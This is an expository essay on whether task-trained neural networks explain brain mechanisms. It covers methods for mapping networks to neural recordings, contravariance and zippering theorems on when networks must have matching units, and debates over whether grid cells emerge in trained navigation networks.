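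Avitan and Golan compared four levels of freedom in fitting the networks to human choices: no fitting at all, one weight per unit, a recombination into ten features, and the full matrix W. As the freedom grew, the simulations identified the source network less often, but the networks predicted human choices better, so a researcher who looked only at prediction would have chosen the full matrix. With the full matrix, several of the 20 networks came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

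One response is to limit how many of a network's units a mapping can use to predict each neuron. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) applies limits from 5 to 1,000 units to predictions of neurons in a monkey's visual areas. Networks with the same design and training data usually have similar scores on such recordings. When the mapping could use only a few units, the scores of trained networks differed more clearly from those of untrained copies, and in V2 the networks differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict. The limit tests whether a network represents information in the same format as the neuron, concentrated in a few units, while the ordinary mapping tests only whether the information is present somewhere in the layer.

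Avitan and Golan also recommend choosing images for which the candidate networks make different predictions. These images distinguish the networks better per trial than random images do.

### Using the mapping that works between animals

Researchers can use data to decide how much freedom to allow when mapping a network to a brain. Cao and Yamins proposed judging a model by the kind of mapping that relates one animal's brain to another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, turned this proposal into a procedure. It defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. Researchers estimate this set from animals, then use it to map between the network and the brain in both directions. In each direction, a good model should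 match the brain as well as another animal of the same species would.

Nobody can search all possible sets of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of candidates. They scored each one by whether it could match the same brain area across subjects while keeping different areas apart:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the average mismatch between an area and the same area in other subjects, and *b* is its average mismatch with other areas. A mapping that is too strict lowers *s* by raising *a*, because even the same area in two subjects fails to match. One that is too loose lowers *s* by reducing *b*, because any area can be mapped closely onto any other.

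Thobani and colleagues first applied the test to copies of one image network, trained from different random starts, treating each copy as if it were an animal. A linear mapping between copies did only moderately well in the middle layers because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum. The sums in one copy were close to linear mappings of the sums in another, but the function disturbed this relation. The relation reappeared in the next layer's sums, and the function disturbed it again, a pattern they call zippering. They therefore built a mapping that undoes the nonlinear function, applies a linear mapping, and then reapplies the function. It predicted about as well as a far more flexible seven-layer network and distinguished the layers better.

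In neurons, the sum corresponds roughly to the input arriving at a cell's synapses and the output to its firing rate, and most recordings capture only the firing rate. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the new mapping predicted the activity of one mouse's neurons from that of other mice's neurons better than a linear mapping did. In scans of people, the linear mapping did at least as well, perhaps because the scanner combines signals from many cells. Mappings that paired individual units predicted activity least accurately in all three populations and also distinguished poorly between areas.

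Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and the ability to tell mechanisms apart do not inherently conflict. The apparent contradiction with Avitan and Golan arises because the two groups tested different abilities. Telling V1 from V4 is easier than telling two rival models of V4 apart, so a mapping that separates the areas may still fail to separate the models. The advice on sparse mappings conflicts more directly. In the human scans, mappings restricted to few units were worse than the ordinary linear mapping at both predicting responses and separating areas, while in the 2026 monkey study the restriction helped tell trained networks from untrained ones. It probably matters whether the mapping predicts a single neuron or a signal pooled from thousands.

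The stronger innovation is the mapping from brain to network. A network that represents everything the brain does, plus a great deal that the brain does not, will still do well when mapped to the brain, because the regression can give the surplus features a weight of zero. The mapping from brain to network has to predict those features too, and it can't do so from the brain's responses. Thobani and colleagues applied this mapping to a network whose units lie on a simulated sheet and whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neurons in the cortex do. It clearly favoured this network over networks without such a layout, whereas mapping from network to brain barely distinguished them.

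*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) reports the corresponding asymmetry in macaque IT. Two monkeys' neurons predicted each other about equally well, but image networks predicted the neurons better than the neurons predicted the networks. Only some network units had clear counterparts in IT, and these were the units that mattered for behaviour. Muzellec and Kar take the symmetry between monkeys as confirmation that the mismatch with the networks is real. However, predicting networks from neurons depends on how much of the brain the electrodes sample, because a feature that seems to be missing may be represented in cells that nobody recorded. Thobani and colleagues list this as a problem still to be studied.

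Mapping in both directions would still not distinguish the two imaginary networks with size and brightness units, because each network's units are weighted sums of the other's. These comparisons also don't involve intervening on any neurons. A network that passes them all has responses like an animal's, which rules out many rival models. But different circuits could produce those responses, unless a hard enough task can be solved in very few ways, as some theorists now argue with formal proofs.

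## Does a hard enough task leave only one way to do it?

Matching responses would be better evidence of a matching mechanism if only a few mechanisms could do the task. Cao and Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. If so, two systems that both solve a very hard task should resemble each other, even if one evolved and engineers trained the other. This is the strongest argument for treating task-optimised networks as explanations, because it gives a reason to expect that a network trained on a task, without any brain data, will arrive at the brain's solution.

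### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. For example, many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. This principle implies that experimenters should start with the realistic version of a task, because the simple version has many solutions that are nothing like the brain's. Experimenters often do the reverse, starting with the simplest version and adding realism later.

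Cao and Yamins acknowledge that their definition makes the principle a tautology. If everything that solves A also solves B, then A cannot have more solutions than B. But the remaining solutions need not be alike. Suppose the dials on the two multiplying boxes ran to 99 instead of 9. The table of 100 products would fail, but a table of 10,000 would work, and so would repeated addition. The harder task rules out many devices but leaves both methods. A size limit could rule out the table, because a box with room for only 1,000 parts could not hold it. Similarly, Cao and Yamins expect their approach to work best when a network is just large enough for its task.

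Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. In one of their four tasks, a network had to remember the last signal it received on each of several channels, and they made the task harder by raising the number of channels from 3 to 32. They trained 50 networks from different random starts and stopped each one at a similar error. To compare two networks' dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from its current one, then measured how much the rules still differed after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

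On all four tasks, harder versions made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. The similarity of their representations did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics. Larger networks were also more alike than smaller ones in both dynamics and weights, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep networks small. So experiments support the principle, but only for some ways of describing a network.

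Training on one task can also produce several distinct kinds of solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) examined 400 networks trained to reproduce a time interval and sorted them into types that extrapolate differently beyond the training data. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same objective developed several internal structures, but most training runs yielded a fairly independent group of units that produced the slow theta rhythm.

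### Why a system is the way it is

A description of a system's parts and activities explains how it works. Cao and Yamins argue that optimisation can also explain why it works that way. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular angles, and a standard formula describes these responses well. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images with as little activity as possible. Its units came to respond to edges in much the same way, although nobody had designed them to. This suggests that V1 neurons respond to edges because doing so encodes images with little activity. Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict V1 responses better than either the formula or the 1996 model. Cao and Yamins therefore think V1 is better understood as the first stage of a system that has to recognise objects.

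This kind of explanation doesn't require anyone to understand the function inside a trained network, so it partly answers Chirimuuta's complaint that such networks are unintelligible. But it depends on which other solutions could have worked. If all good solutions share a feature, any system that does the task well must have it, but if there are many different solutions, the one we observe may be an accident of history.

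Biologists reason the same way about convergent evolution. Swimming animals in several lineages evolved fins independently, and the fins are alike in ways that matter for swimming. Their internal structure can still differ. For example, a dolphin's flipper contains finger bones, which a shark's fin lacks.

Cao and Yamins adapt the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories, to argue that networks and brains have converged. There are vastly more ways to get neurons' responses to new pictures wrong than right, so a network that gets them right without training on neural data probably shares something important with the brain. They compare this reasoning with the discovery of the structure of DNA, where the X-ray pattern would have been very unlikely if the real molecule had differed much from the proposed model. They also note that untrained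 and shallower networks predict neurons' responses less well.

The argument only works if wrong models usually predict badly. In Han and colleagues' ground-truth test, wrong designs often predicted almost as well as the right one, and sometimes better. Among the networks that recognise objects most accurately, further gains in accuracy have also stopped improving predictions of neural activity.

Cao and Yamins don't claim that every feature of the brain has an explanation of this kind. An animal's ancestry or development may have restricted what could evolve, and a species may have ended up with one of several good solutions by chance. A network trained on the same task would then reveal little about the brain, even if biologists had observed only one solution in nature.

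### When two networks must have matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about layered networks. One nonlinear function they cover is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, which is a linear mapping plus constants, turns the weighted sums of A's units into those of B's for every input x in the task:

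z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

The matrix T must preserve all the information about A's sums. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in A also has its own partner in B whose sum differs from its own only by a constant factor. Weakly aligned layers therefore contain the same information, and strongly aligned layers also divide it among their units in the same way.

The two imaginary networks from earlier, the first with units for size, s, and brightness, c, and the second with units for s + c and s − c, are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned. Now measure size and brightness relative to their averages, so that they can be negative, and apply ReLU to every unit. If brightness stays at 2 while size rises from −1 to 1, the outputs are:

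| s | max(s, 0) | max(c, 0) | max(s + c, 0) | max(s − c, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The first network's size unit stays at 0 and then rises to 1. In the second network, one unit rises in equal steps and the other doesn't change. Any weighted sum of those two units, plus a constant, must also change in equal steps, so it can't produce 0, 0, 1. If the first network's next layer uses the size unit, the two networks are no longer even weakly aligned there.

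This happens because ReLU puts a kink in each unit's response where its summed input crosses zero, and an affine map cannot create a kink where there was none. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, their kinks must be in the same places, so their units match.

The kinks matter only if the task's inputs fall on both sides of them. If s > c > 0 in every picture, all four sums are positive, ReLU changes nothing, and the networks remain weakly aligned without having matching units. Yamins and Nayebi therefore call a unit's axis (the direction along which its own sum varies) "used" if the task's inputs take the sum both above and below zero and the unit's output has a nonzero weight in the next layer. They measure a task's difficulty at a layer by m(ε), the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given architecture can reduce its error to ε.

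Their weak–strong equivalence theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of A has its own match in B. This assumes that the units' kinks are distinct. If A's error is at most ε and its layer has d units, the share of those units with a match is at least:

m(ε) / d

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 400 of them, at least 40% of the units must match. If the task requires only ten, just 1% are guaranteed to match.

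Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows for errors. In this version, the guaranteed share falls by an amount that depends on the square of the alignment errors divided by the square of a constant. They prove that this constant is positive but don't calculate it for any network. If the constant is very small, the guaranteed share could fall below zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

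### How alignment spreads back through the layers

The zippering theorem partly explains why two networks would be aligned in the first place, which weak–strong equivalence does not. If two networks are weakly aligned at a final layer and the layers below are minimal (roughly, every unit leaves a kink of its own and none is redundant), then their units match in every compared layer below. The only exceptions are special settings of the weights that would have zero probability if the weights were drawn evenly from all possible values.

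The proof works backwards from the final layer, where each sum combines ReLU outputs from the layer below. Because the networks' final layers agree up to an affine map, the kinks produced by those outputs must also agree. Each unit has its own kink, so matching the kinks pairs up the units one layer down. With that layer aligned, the same step applies to the layer below it.

In deep layers, a unit's kink comes in several pieces because earlier units bend the boundary where its sum crosses zero. The ReLU proof needs all the pieces from one unit to match pieces from a single unit in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi first assume this, then prove that it almost always holds. They also prove the theorem for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They had long suspected such a theorem was true, and found the key steps while working with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro.

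This theorem also has a version with errors. The share of units in layer r that match with accuracy θ, where 1 is a perfect match, is at least:

1 − e² (L_r² × … × L_{s−1}²) / ((1 − θ)² d_r)

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer s, d_r is the number of units in layer r, and each L limits how much the error can grow going back one layer. If every L were 2, going back ten layers could multiply e² by about a million.

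The paper reports no new experiments. Its main evidence is the zippering in Thobani and colleagues' copies of an image network, where alignment dropped after each nonlinear function and recovered in the next layer's sums. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop as a sign that the task uses the units. But if the units matched one to one up to a positive factor, as the exact theorem concludes, ReLU would preserve the match. The drop therefore also suggests that these copies were some way from the ideal case, as does the poor performance of one-to-one mappings in the same study. However, other studies that Yamins and Nayebi cite found more one-to-one matches between image networks than chance would produce.

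### Are real networks and brains minimal?

Without minimality, the same function can have very different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for a two-layer linear network. Multiplying the first layer's weights by an invertible matrix Q, and the second layer's by its inverse, changes the hidden activity but not the output:

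(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

This let the researchers choose a solution whose hidden activity formed an elephant when plotted, and the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

ReLU rules out most choices of Q, for the reason shown in the size and brightness example, but hidden activity can still vary in other ways. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it gave any training image. They could also change which images the network represented as similar while preserving its outputs exactly, for example by adding units that the next layer ignores. The minimality condition excludes such additions, so these results don't contradict the zippering theorem, but they show how much its conclusion depends on that condition.

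Requiring the linear networks to be robust to noise in their weights forced their representations to reflect the task, because it favours solutions with small hidden activity and small output weights. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not. Since real synapses also fluctuate, the effect of weight noise gives some reason to expect brains to avoid arbitrary representations. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are minimal because this saves energy. However, noise doesn't penalise every kind of redundancy equally. In the digit network, performance was less fragile with duplicated units than with the other additions, because averaging over the copies cancelled some of the noise.

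Yamins and Nayebi argue that large artificial networks may need a large share of the units in a layer, since larger models trained on more data keep reducing their errors and so seem to use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, and they say researchers would have to remove units or retrain narrower networks to measure the share.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the weights differed more on harder tasks because networks can reorder or rescale their units, or contain redundant and unused ones. But Huang and colleagues' measure did not depend on the order of the units, and their activation function, tanh, does not allow rescaling except for a change of sign. Of the suggested causes, that mainly leaves redundant and unused units. If those were the cause, these networks were not minimal.

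Some small nervous systems also seem to have many solutions to the same task. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) discuss a search through 20 million versions of a model of the crustacean pyloric circuit, which generates a rhythm. Versions whose synaptic strengths varied by a factor of about 100 produced the same rhythm. They also describe an experiment on two crab circuits that behaved alike under normal conditions and under one disturbance, but differently under another. They therefore argue that researchers must test whether solutions behave differently in conditions for which they were not selected, as well as count them. A defender of contravariance could reply that producing a simple rhythm is not a hard task.

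### The same design, the same task

The theorems compare networks of the same general kind. The networks can have different numbers of layers and units, as long as the layers can be paired, but they must use the same nonlinear function. In transformers, the design behind current language models, Yamins and Nayebi find that strong alignment applies to the hidden units and attention heads inside each block, but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. They leave open whether training tends to produce the special weight settings for which zippering fails.

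Brains fit the theorems' assumptions less well. Cortical neurons fire in pulses and receive feedback from later areas, whereas the main proofs assume a simple chain of layers. Yamins and Nayebi discuss how to extend the argument to recurrent networks. The extended argument would still be hard to test, because the theorems are about aligning the summed inputs to each unit, and most recordings capture only a neuron's output.

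Nobody has measured m(ε) for a realistic task. Without an independent measure of difficulty, anyone can blame a failed match on a task that was too easy or was not the one the brain evolved to do. Cao and Yamins accept that labelling photographs is only a stand-in for what primates need vision for, so they expect some differences between networks and brains. Navigation may provide a clearer test, because researchers can check whether trained networks develop grid cells like the brain's. Researchers have found different algorithms in networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock.

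Two networks that do the same task also aren't guaranteed to align at the final layer, where zippering starts. Both can label every photograph correctly even if no affine map relates their final scores, because the label depends only on which score is highest. The gap between networks and brains is even wider, since the best linear mappings from networks leave about half of the explainable variance in IT unpredicted. Because this starting error is so large and nobody has calculated the constants in the theorems, they don't yet guarantee any particular degree of match between a network and a brain.

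### Representation or mechanism?

The theorems are mainly about representation, meaning which inputs drive each unit and how strongly. In the ideal case, the zippering proof also recovers the weights that connect the matched units to the next layer. Two minimal artificial networks of the same kind with matching representations would therefore also share a mechanism, because they would be the same circuit with its units renumbered and, for ReLU, rescaled.

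Applied to a brain, this reasoning assumes that the tissue works like a network of that kind, which is part of what it is meant to establish. A circuit with feedback could produce the same responses by passing signals repeatedly through a few groups of cells instead of through a long chain of layers. The demands of object recognition may explain why V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles, but we would still not know whether this selectivity comes from how their excitatory inputs are arranged or from inhibition by neighbouring cells. To find out, an experimenter could silence the inhibitory cells and record whether the neurons still prefer the same angles.

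## Do networks trained to navigate explain the brain's grid cells?

The idea that a hard task forces networks and brains into similar solutions is difficult to test on vision, because nobody has a detailed, well-supported account of how the visual pathway recognises objects. Neuroscientists know more about part of the brain's navigation system. In 2005 they discovered grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats, an area that sends signals to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of the points of a triangular lattice that covers the floor. Each place cell, in the hippocampus, fires at one or a few places that form no regular pattern.

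Most researchers think that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Rats that have wandered for one to three metres without outside cues can still head straight home. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review by Dorrell and Whittington (2026), lists four facts that a theory should explain. First, each grid cell fires at the points of a lattice. Second, grid cells form groups called modules, whose members have the same lattice shifted by different amounts. Third, each animal has a handful of modules with different lattice spacings. Fourth, alongside the ordinary grid cells are conjunctive cells, which fire at lattice points only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

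### A pattern that moves with the animal

The leading mechanistic account is the continuous attractor network. In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2008) simulated one with 16,384 neurons on a square sheet. Each neuron inhibits a ring of neurons around it, and all receive steady excitatory input. If the inhibition is strong enough, the activity settles into blobs arranged in a triangular lattice. Shifting the whole lattice across the sheet gives another equally stable pattern, so the network can hold any position in a continuous range. If noise distorts the lattice, the inhibition restores it.

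To track the animal, the pattern has to move when the animal moves. Burak and Fiete gave each neuron a preferred compass direction and calculated its activity s from:

τ ds_i/dt + s_i = f[Σ_j W_ij s_j + B_i]

W_ij = W₀(x_i − x_j − l e_j)

B_i = 1 + α e_i · v

Here τ is a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and f replaces negative values with zero. W_ij is the connection from neuron j to neuron i. It depends on their positions x on the sheet through W₀, the ring of inhibition. The vector e_j points in neuron j's preferred direction, and l shifts its ring two neurons that way. The input B_i depends on the animal's velocity v.

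When the animal stands still, neurons that prefer opposite directions balance each other and the pattern stays still. If the animal runs north at one metre per second, the input to the "north" neurons rises by about 10% and the input to the "south" neurons falls by the same amount. The rings of the north neurons are centred slightly to the north, so the pattern drifts north. One blob after another passes over each neuron, so the neuron fires at regular intervals as the animal crosses the floor.

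Burak and Fiete joined the opposite edges of the sheet, so that a blob leaving on one side reappears on the other. They fed this network a real rat's recorded movements, which covered 260 metres in 20 minutes, and its position estimate was off by less than 15 centimetres, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 centimetres. They estimated that such networks can track position accurately for one to ten minutes with realistic noise. A sheet with free edges also worked, but it needed careful tuning because its pattern tended to rotate or stick.

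Burak and Fiete's model is mechanistic, but they chose its connections to produce the lattice rather than basing them on measurements of real wiring. They noted how little anyone knew about the strengths of the real synapses. In Craver's terms, they had a how-possibly model that needed evidence about its parts.

### Which predictions recordings have borne out

The main prediction is that two neurons on the same blob, which fire together wherever the pattern moves, should keep doing so when the animal changes rooms or loses sensory cues. In a rival theory, each cell produces its own grid by combining two rhythms, so without cues the cells' grids should shift relative to each other. Burak and Fiete also predicted that if a familiar room is stretched and the cells' grids stretch with it, the relationships between cells will stay the same, because the pattern on the sheet keeps its shape and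 moves more slowly along the stretched direction.

Later recordings showed these stable relationships across environments and in sleep. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, then tested whether the activity of whole modules forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A repeating pattern returns to its starting point when it shifts far enough in either of two directions, so its possible states form a torus. The researchers recorded from hundreds of grid cells at once in three rats. While the rats foraged in an open box, activity in all six modules identified formed a torus.

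Any set of cells with identical but shifted lattices would produce a torus in an open box, however the cells were wired. The evidence is stronger when the outside world does not supply the regularity. The torus remained when rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the individual cells' grids. It also appeared in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, and cells mostly kept their places on it. Its absence from the other modules may be due to small samples or a mixture of cell types. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) also found the torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, which limited their movement to one dimension.

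Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural rhythms play a key role in the appearance of the torus in grid-cell activity, so recurrent wiring may not be the only cause. In the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024), attractors with different geometries produced single-cell maps with similar spacing and regularity, so researchers cannot infer an attractor's shape from a single cell's map alone.

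In the attractor account, ordinary grid cells excite conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and these project back to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the direction of travel. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) estimated connections from spike timing in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, and according to Dorrell and Whittington, the estimates match this shifted arrangement. This evidence about the mechanism's parts brings the account closer to a how-actually model, although spike timing is an indirect way to measure a connection. Other predictions remain untested, including some about how the network should recover from a disturbance.

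### Grid-like units in trained networks

The attractor model does not explain why evolution would have favoured a lattice, since its builders chose the connections to produce one. Researchers hoped to answer that by training recurrent networks to report a simulated animal's position in a square arena from the animal's velocity. After training, they map where each hidden unit is active and compute a grid score for the unit, which measures how closely the map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees.

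In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Cueva and Wei (2018) found that some units in their trained networks had grid-like maps, some responded near walls and some responded in parallel bands. All three types resemble cells in the brain, but the networks' grids were often square, while those of real grid cells are hexagonal.

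In the same year, Banino and colleagues trained a larger network and reported hexagonal grids. They then used the network in an artificial agent that navigated mazes. When they removed a barrier, only agents with grid units took the shortcut it had blocked, as Nautilus reported in *Artificial neural nets grow brainlike navigation cells*. Banino took this as proof of principle that grid cells are used for shortcuts. But Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that these units' grid scores were no higher than those of smoothed random noise.

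Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons from a simpler network, and first explained why in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (2019). Their networks report position through simulated place cells, each with a target level of activity for every location. With broad, bell-shaped targets, the hidden units formed square grids. The grids became irregular when each target had a centre-surround shape, with a peak at one place and a ring of below-zero activity around it. When the team also prevented the hidden units' activity from going negative, the grids became hexagonal.

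Their theory starts from the fact that any spatial map is a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel stripes. A network that must reproduce its targets efficiently will use the waves that contribute most to them. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) target consists mainly of the broadest waves. Subtracting a wider bell removes these, so the largest contributions come from waves of some intermediate spacing, with stripes in every direction. Requiring activity to be non-negative then favours sets of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

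The same mathematics explains the blobs in the attractor network. Burak and Fiete put the ring of inhibition into the connections between grid cells, while Sorscher and colleagues put it into the output the network has to produce.

### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) objected that this output effectively contained the answer. Fiete had also co-written the attractor paper. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the units' nonlinear function, the training algorithm and the position targets. Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres. Fewer than 10% of these had even one hidden unit with a grid score above 0.8, the threshold the researchers used to call a unit grid-like.

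That percentage depends on which settings the team chose to try, and they concentrated on ones that had worked in earlier papers. Comparing the training targets is more informative. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, a distance and an angle, or Gaussian place-cell activity did not develop grid cells. Lattices appeared reliably only with a particular centre-surround target called a difference of softmaxes.

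A softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they sum to one, so subtracting one softmax from another leaves values that sum to zero. This cancels the flat component of the target. The earlier papers used softmaxes in their code but described the target as the difference of two Gaussians of equal height. The wider of two such Gaussians has the larger sum, so a large flat component remains after subtraction. Networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the target as described did not form grids.

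The results were also sensitive to the target's width. Twelve centimetres worked well, but 11 and 13 did not. When grids appeared, they formed a single module in almost every run, and their spacing increased with the target's width. The spacing therefore resulted from the programmer's choice and could not count as a prediction about the brain.

Real place cells have firing fields of varying width, often fire in several places and show no inhibitory ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the training targets several fields of varying width, the networks still located the animal accurately but no longer developed grid patterns.

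### What each side established

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already accounted for these findings. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group showed grids at all widths from 11 to 13 centimetres in networks with 4,096 hidden units, four times as many as in the challenge. They also argued that Gaussian targets could produce lattices with suitable settings, and provided new code that produced them.

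Schaeffer and colleagues then ran networks of the larger size on widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and again found that small changes could eliminate the grids. The new code for Gaussian targets used a more complex architecture and randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training (dropout). With little or no dropout, the grids disappeared but the network could still path-integrate. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that preventing negative activity increased the number of square grids as well as hexagonal ones, contrary to the theory.

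The two sides disagree less on the central point than their exchange suggests. According to the summary of Sorscher's 2023 paper, non-negative activity and centre-surround outputs are essential, which is much of what Schaeffer and colleagues found when they challenged this work. One of the three architectures in Sorscher's paper also formed hexagons without path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the task alone does not produce grid cells in networks of this kind, contrary to the headline claims of several papers. Sorscher and colleagues had shown which additional conditions favour a hexagonal lattice, and largely why.

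They still disagree about whether it is reasonable to assume those conditions hold in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington point out that the brain could simply use the settings that work, so sensitivity to settings is not a decisive objection. They consider the choice of target a more serious problem. In the recurrent networks, Sorscher and colleagues interpret the inhibitory ring as grid cells exciting the place cells for the current location and inhibiting their neighbours. That would be an interesting prediction about how the two areas are connected, but there is no evidence for it yet.

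### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington's review gives path integration a more specific role than either Sorscher or Schaeffer did. Models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal grids, but these fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, unlike the grids in real modules. When the models must also path-integrate, their grids all have the same orientation.

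The cells in a module fire on identical lattices that are shifted relative to one another, which makes it easy to update the estimate of the animal's position. The active cell and the direction of the animal's step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. If each cell had its own scattered set of firing places, the brain would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells. The navigation task therefore helps to explain why the cells in a module share a lattice, but it does not by itself explain why the lattice is hexagonal.

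The number of modules depends on how the training objective measures the quality of the code. Some objectives keep rewarding a network for separating two positions that it already distinguishes well, while others stop once the positions are far enough apart. Dorrell and Whittington optimised a small population of non-negative units under each kind:

| Reward for separating positions | Without path integration | With path integration |
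|---|---|---|
| Continues without limit | Place cells | One grid module |
| Stops once they are distinct | Cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

Place cells were best in all four cases when there were more neurons than positions. The same objective can therefore favour place cells or grid cells depending on the number of neurons, so it is risky to infer the brain's objective from the cells alone.

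Newer networks are trained without place-cell targets. In 2023, Schaeffer, Fiete and others trained one only to keep its internal states consistent with its movements and distinct for different places, within some limits on its activity. It developed several aligned modules. According to MIT's *New AI models emulate natural intelligence*, the coding properties of real grid cells inspired this design, so the modules are not a surprising prediction. But the network avoids a weakness of earlier networks, whose training relied on information about absolute position that an animal does not have.

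Grid and place cells can also emerge together. Whittington and colleagues trained a model of the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus to predict what an animal would sense next. Its entorhinal units developed hexagonal grids, and its hippocampal units, which combine the entorhinal signal with sensory input, came to fire in particular places. The researchers therefore didn't have to specify the place cells in advance, although they did fix the division into modules.

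### What a grid-like unit is evidence for

The attractor model path-integrates with conjunctive cells, which represent position and direction together, and the brain appears to do the same. None of the trained networks in the review has been reported to do so. In many of the most successful ones, including the 2023 network with several modules, this is because the design lets the animal's velocity change the connection weights directly, so no unit has to represent both.

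Networks with fixed weights could in principle learn the same solution as attractor models. Sorscher and colleagues concluded that theirs had learned a generalised version of the published attractor models, but later studies that Dorrell and Whittington discuss point to a different mechanism. In the networks from those studies, units that fire in parallel bands seem to do the path integration. Two groups of these units track movement along different directions, each with a ring-shaped attractor. The grid units combine the bands because the training objective rewards a grid-like output, and the networks can still path-integrate without them.

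In mice, by contrast, removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells, left other spatially tuned cells intact and impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues are more cautious, because grid cells are difficult to separate from the rest of the area. The manipulation is less precise than deleting chosen units from a network, but it gives some reason to think that grid cells perform a function in the brain that grid units do not perform in these networks.

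This difference did not show up in how well networks predicted neural activity. In 2021 Nayebi, Yamins and colleagues found that networks with centre-surround targets explained nearly as much of the variation in a mouse's entorhinal activity as other mice's activity did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the fitting procedure partly explains this result. They trained networks with the same architectures and found that those whose maps varied along more independent dimensions, giving a linear mapping more signals to combine, tended to have higher published scores. They described the correlation, which came from a small set of architectures, as preliminary.

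A grid-like unit is therefore better evidence about why a lattice might be useful than about how the brain computes position. Even the evidence about usefulness depends on comparing networks trained on different objectives. If grids appear under many versions of an objective but disappear when one requirement is dropped, that requirement probably helps to explain them, just as path integration probably helps to explain their shared alignment. If grids appear only with one unusual training target, they mostly reflect what was built into that target.

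## What does a model fitted to predict data explain?

Researchers trained the navigation networks without data from inside a brain, which is perhaps why the networks track position differently from one. A model fitted to enough data from the system itself can predict accurately even in situations absent from its training. In a brain, it is hard to check whether such a model has also captured the mechanism. Physicists already know why planets move as they do, so fitting a model to planetary orbits is a good way to test this.

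### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which allowed him to predict planets' positions very precisely. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force F that pulls the sun and the planet together:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. We can also use Newton's law to answer questions that we can't answer with Kepler's ellipses, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

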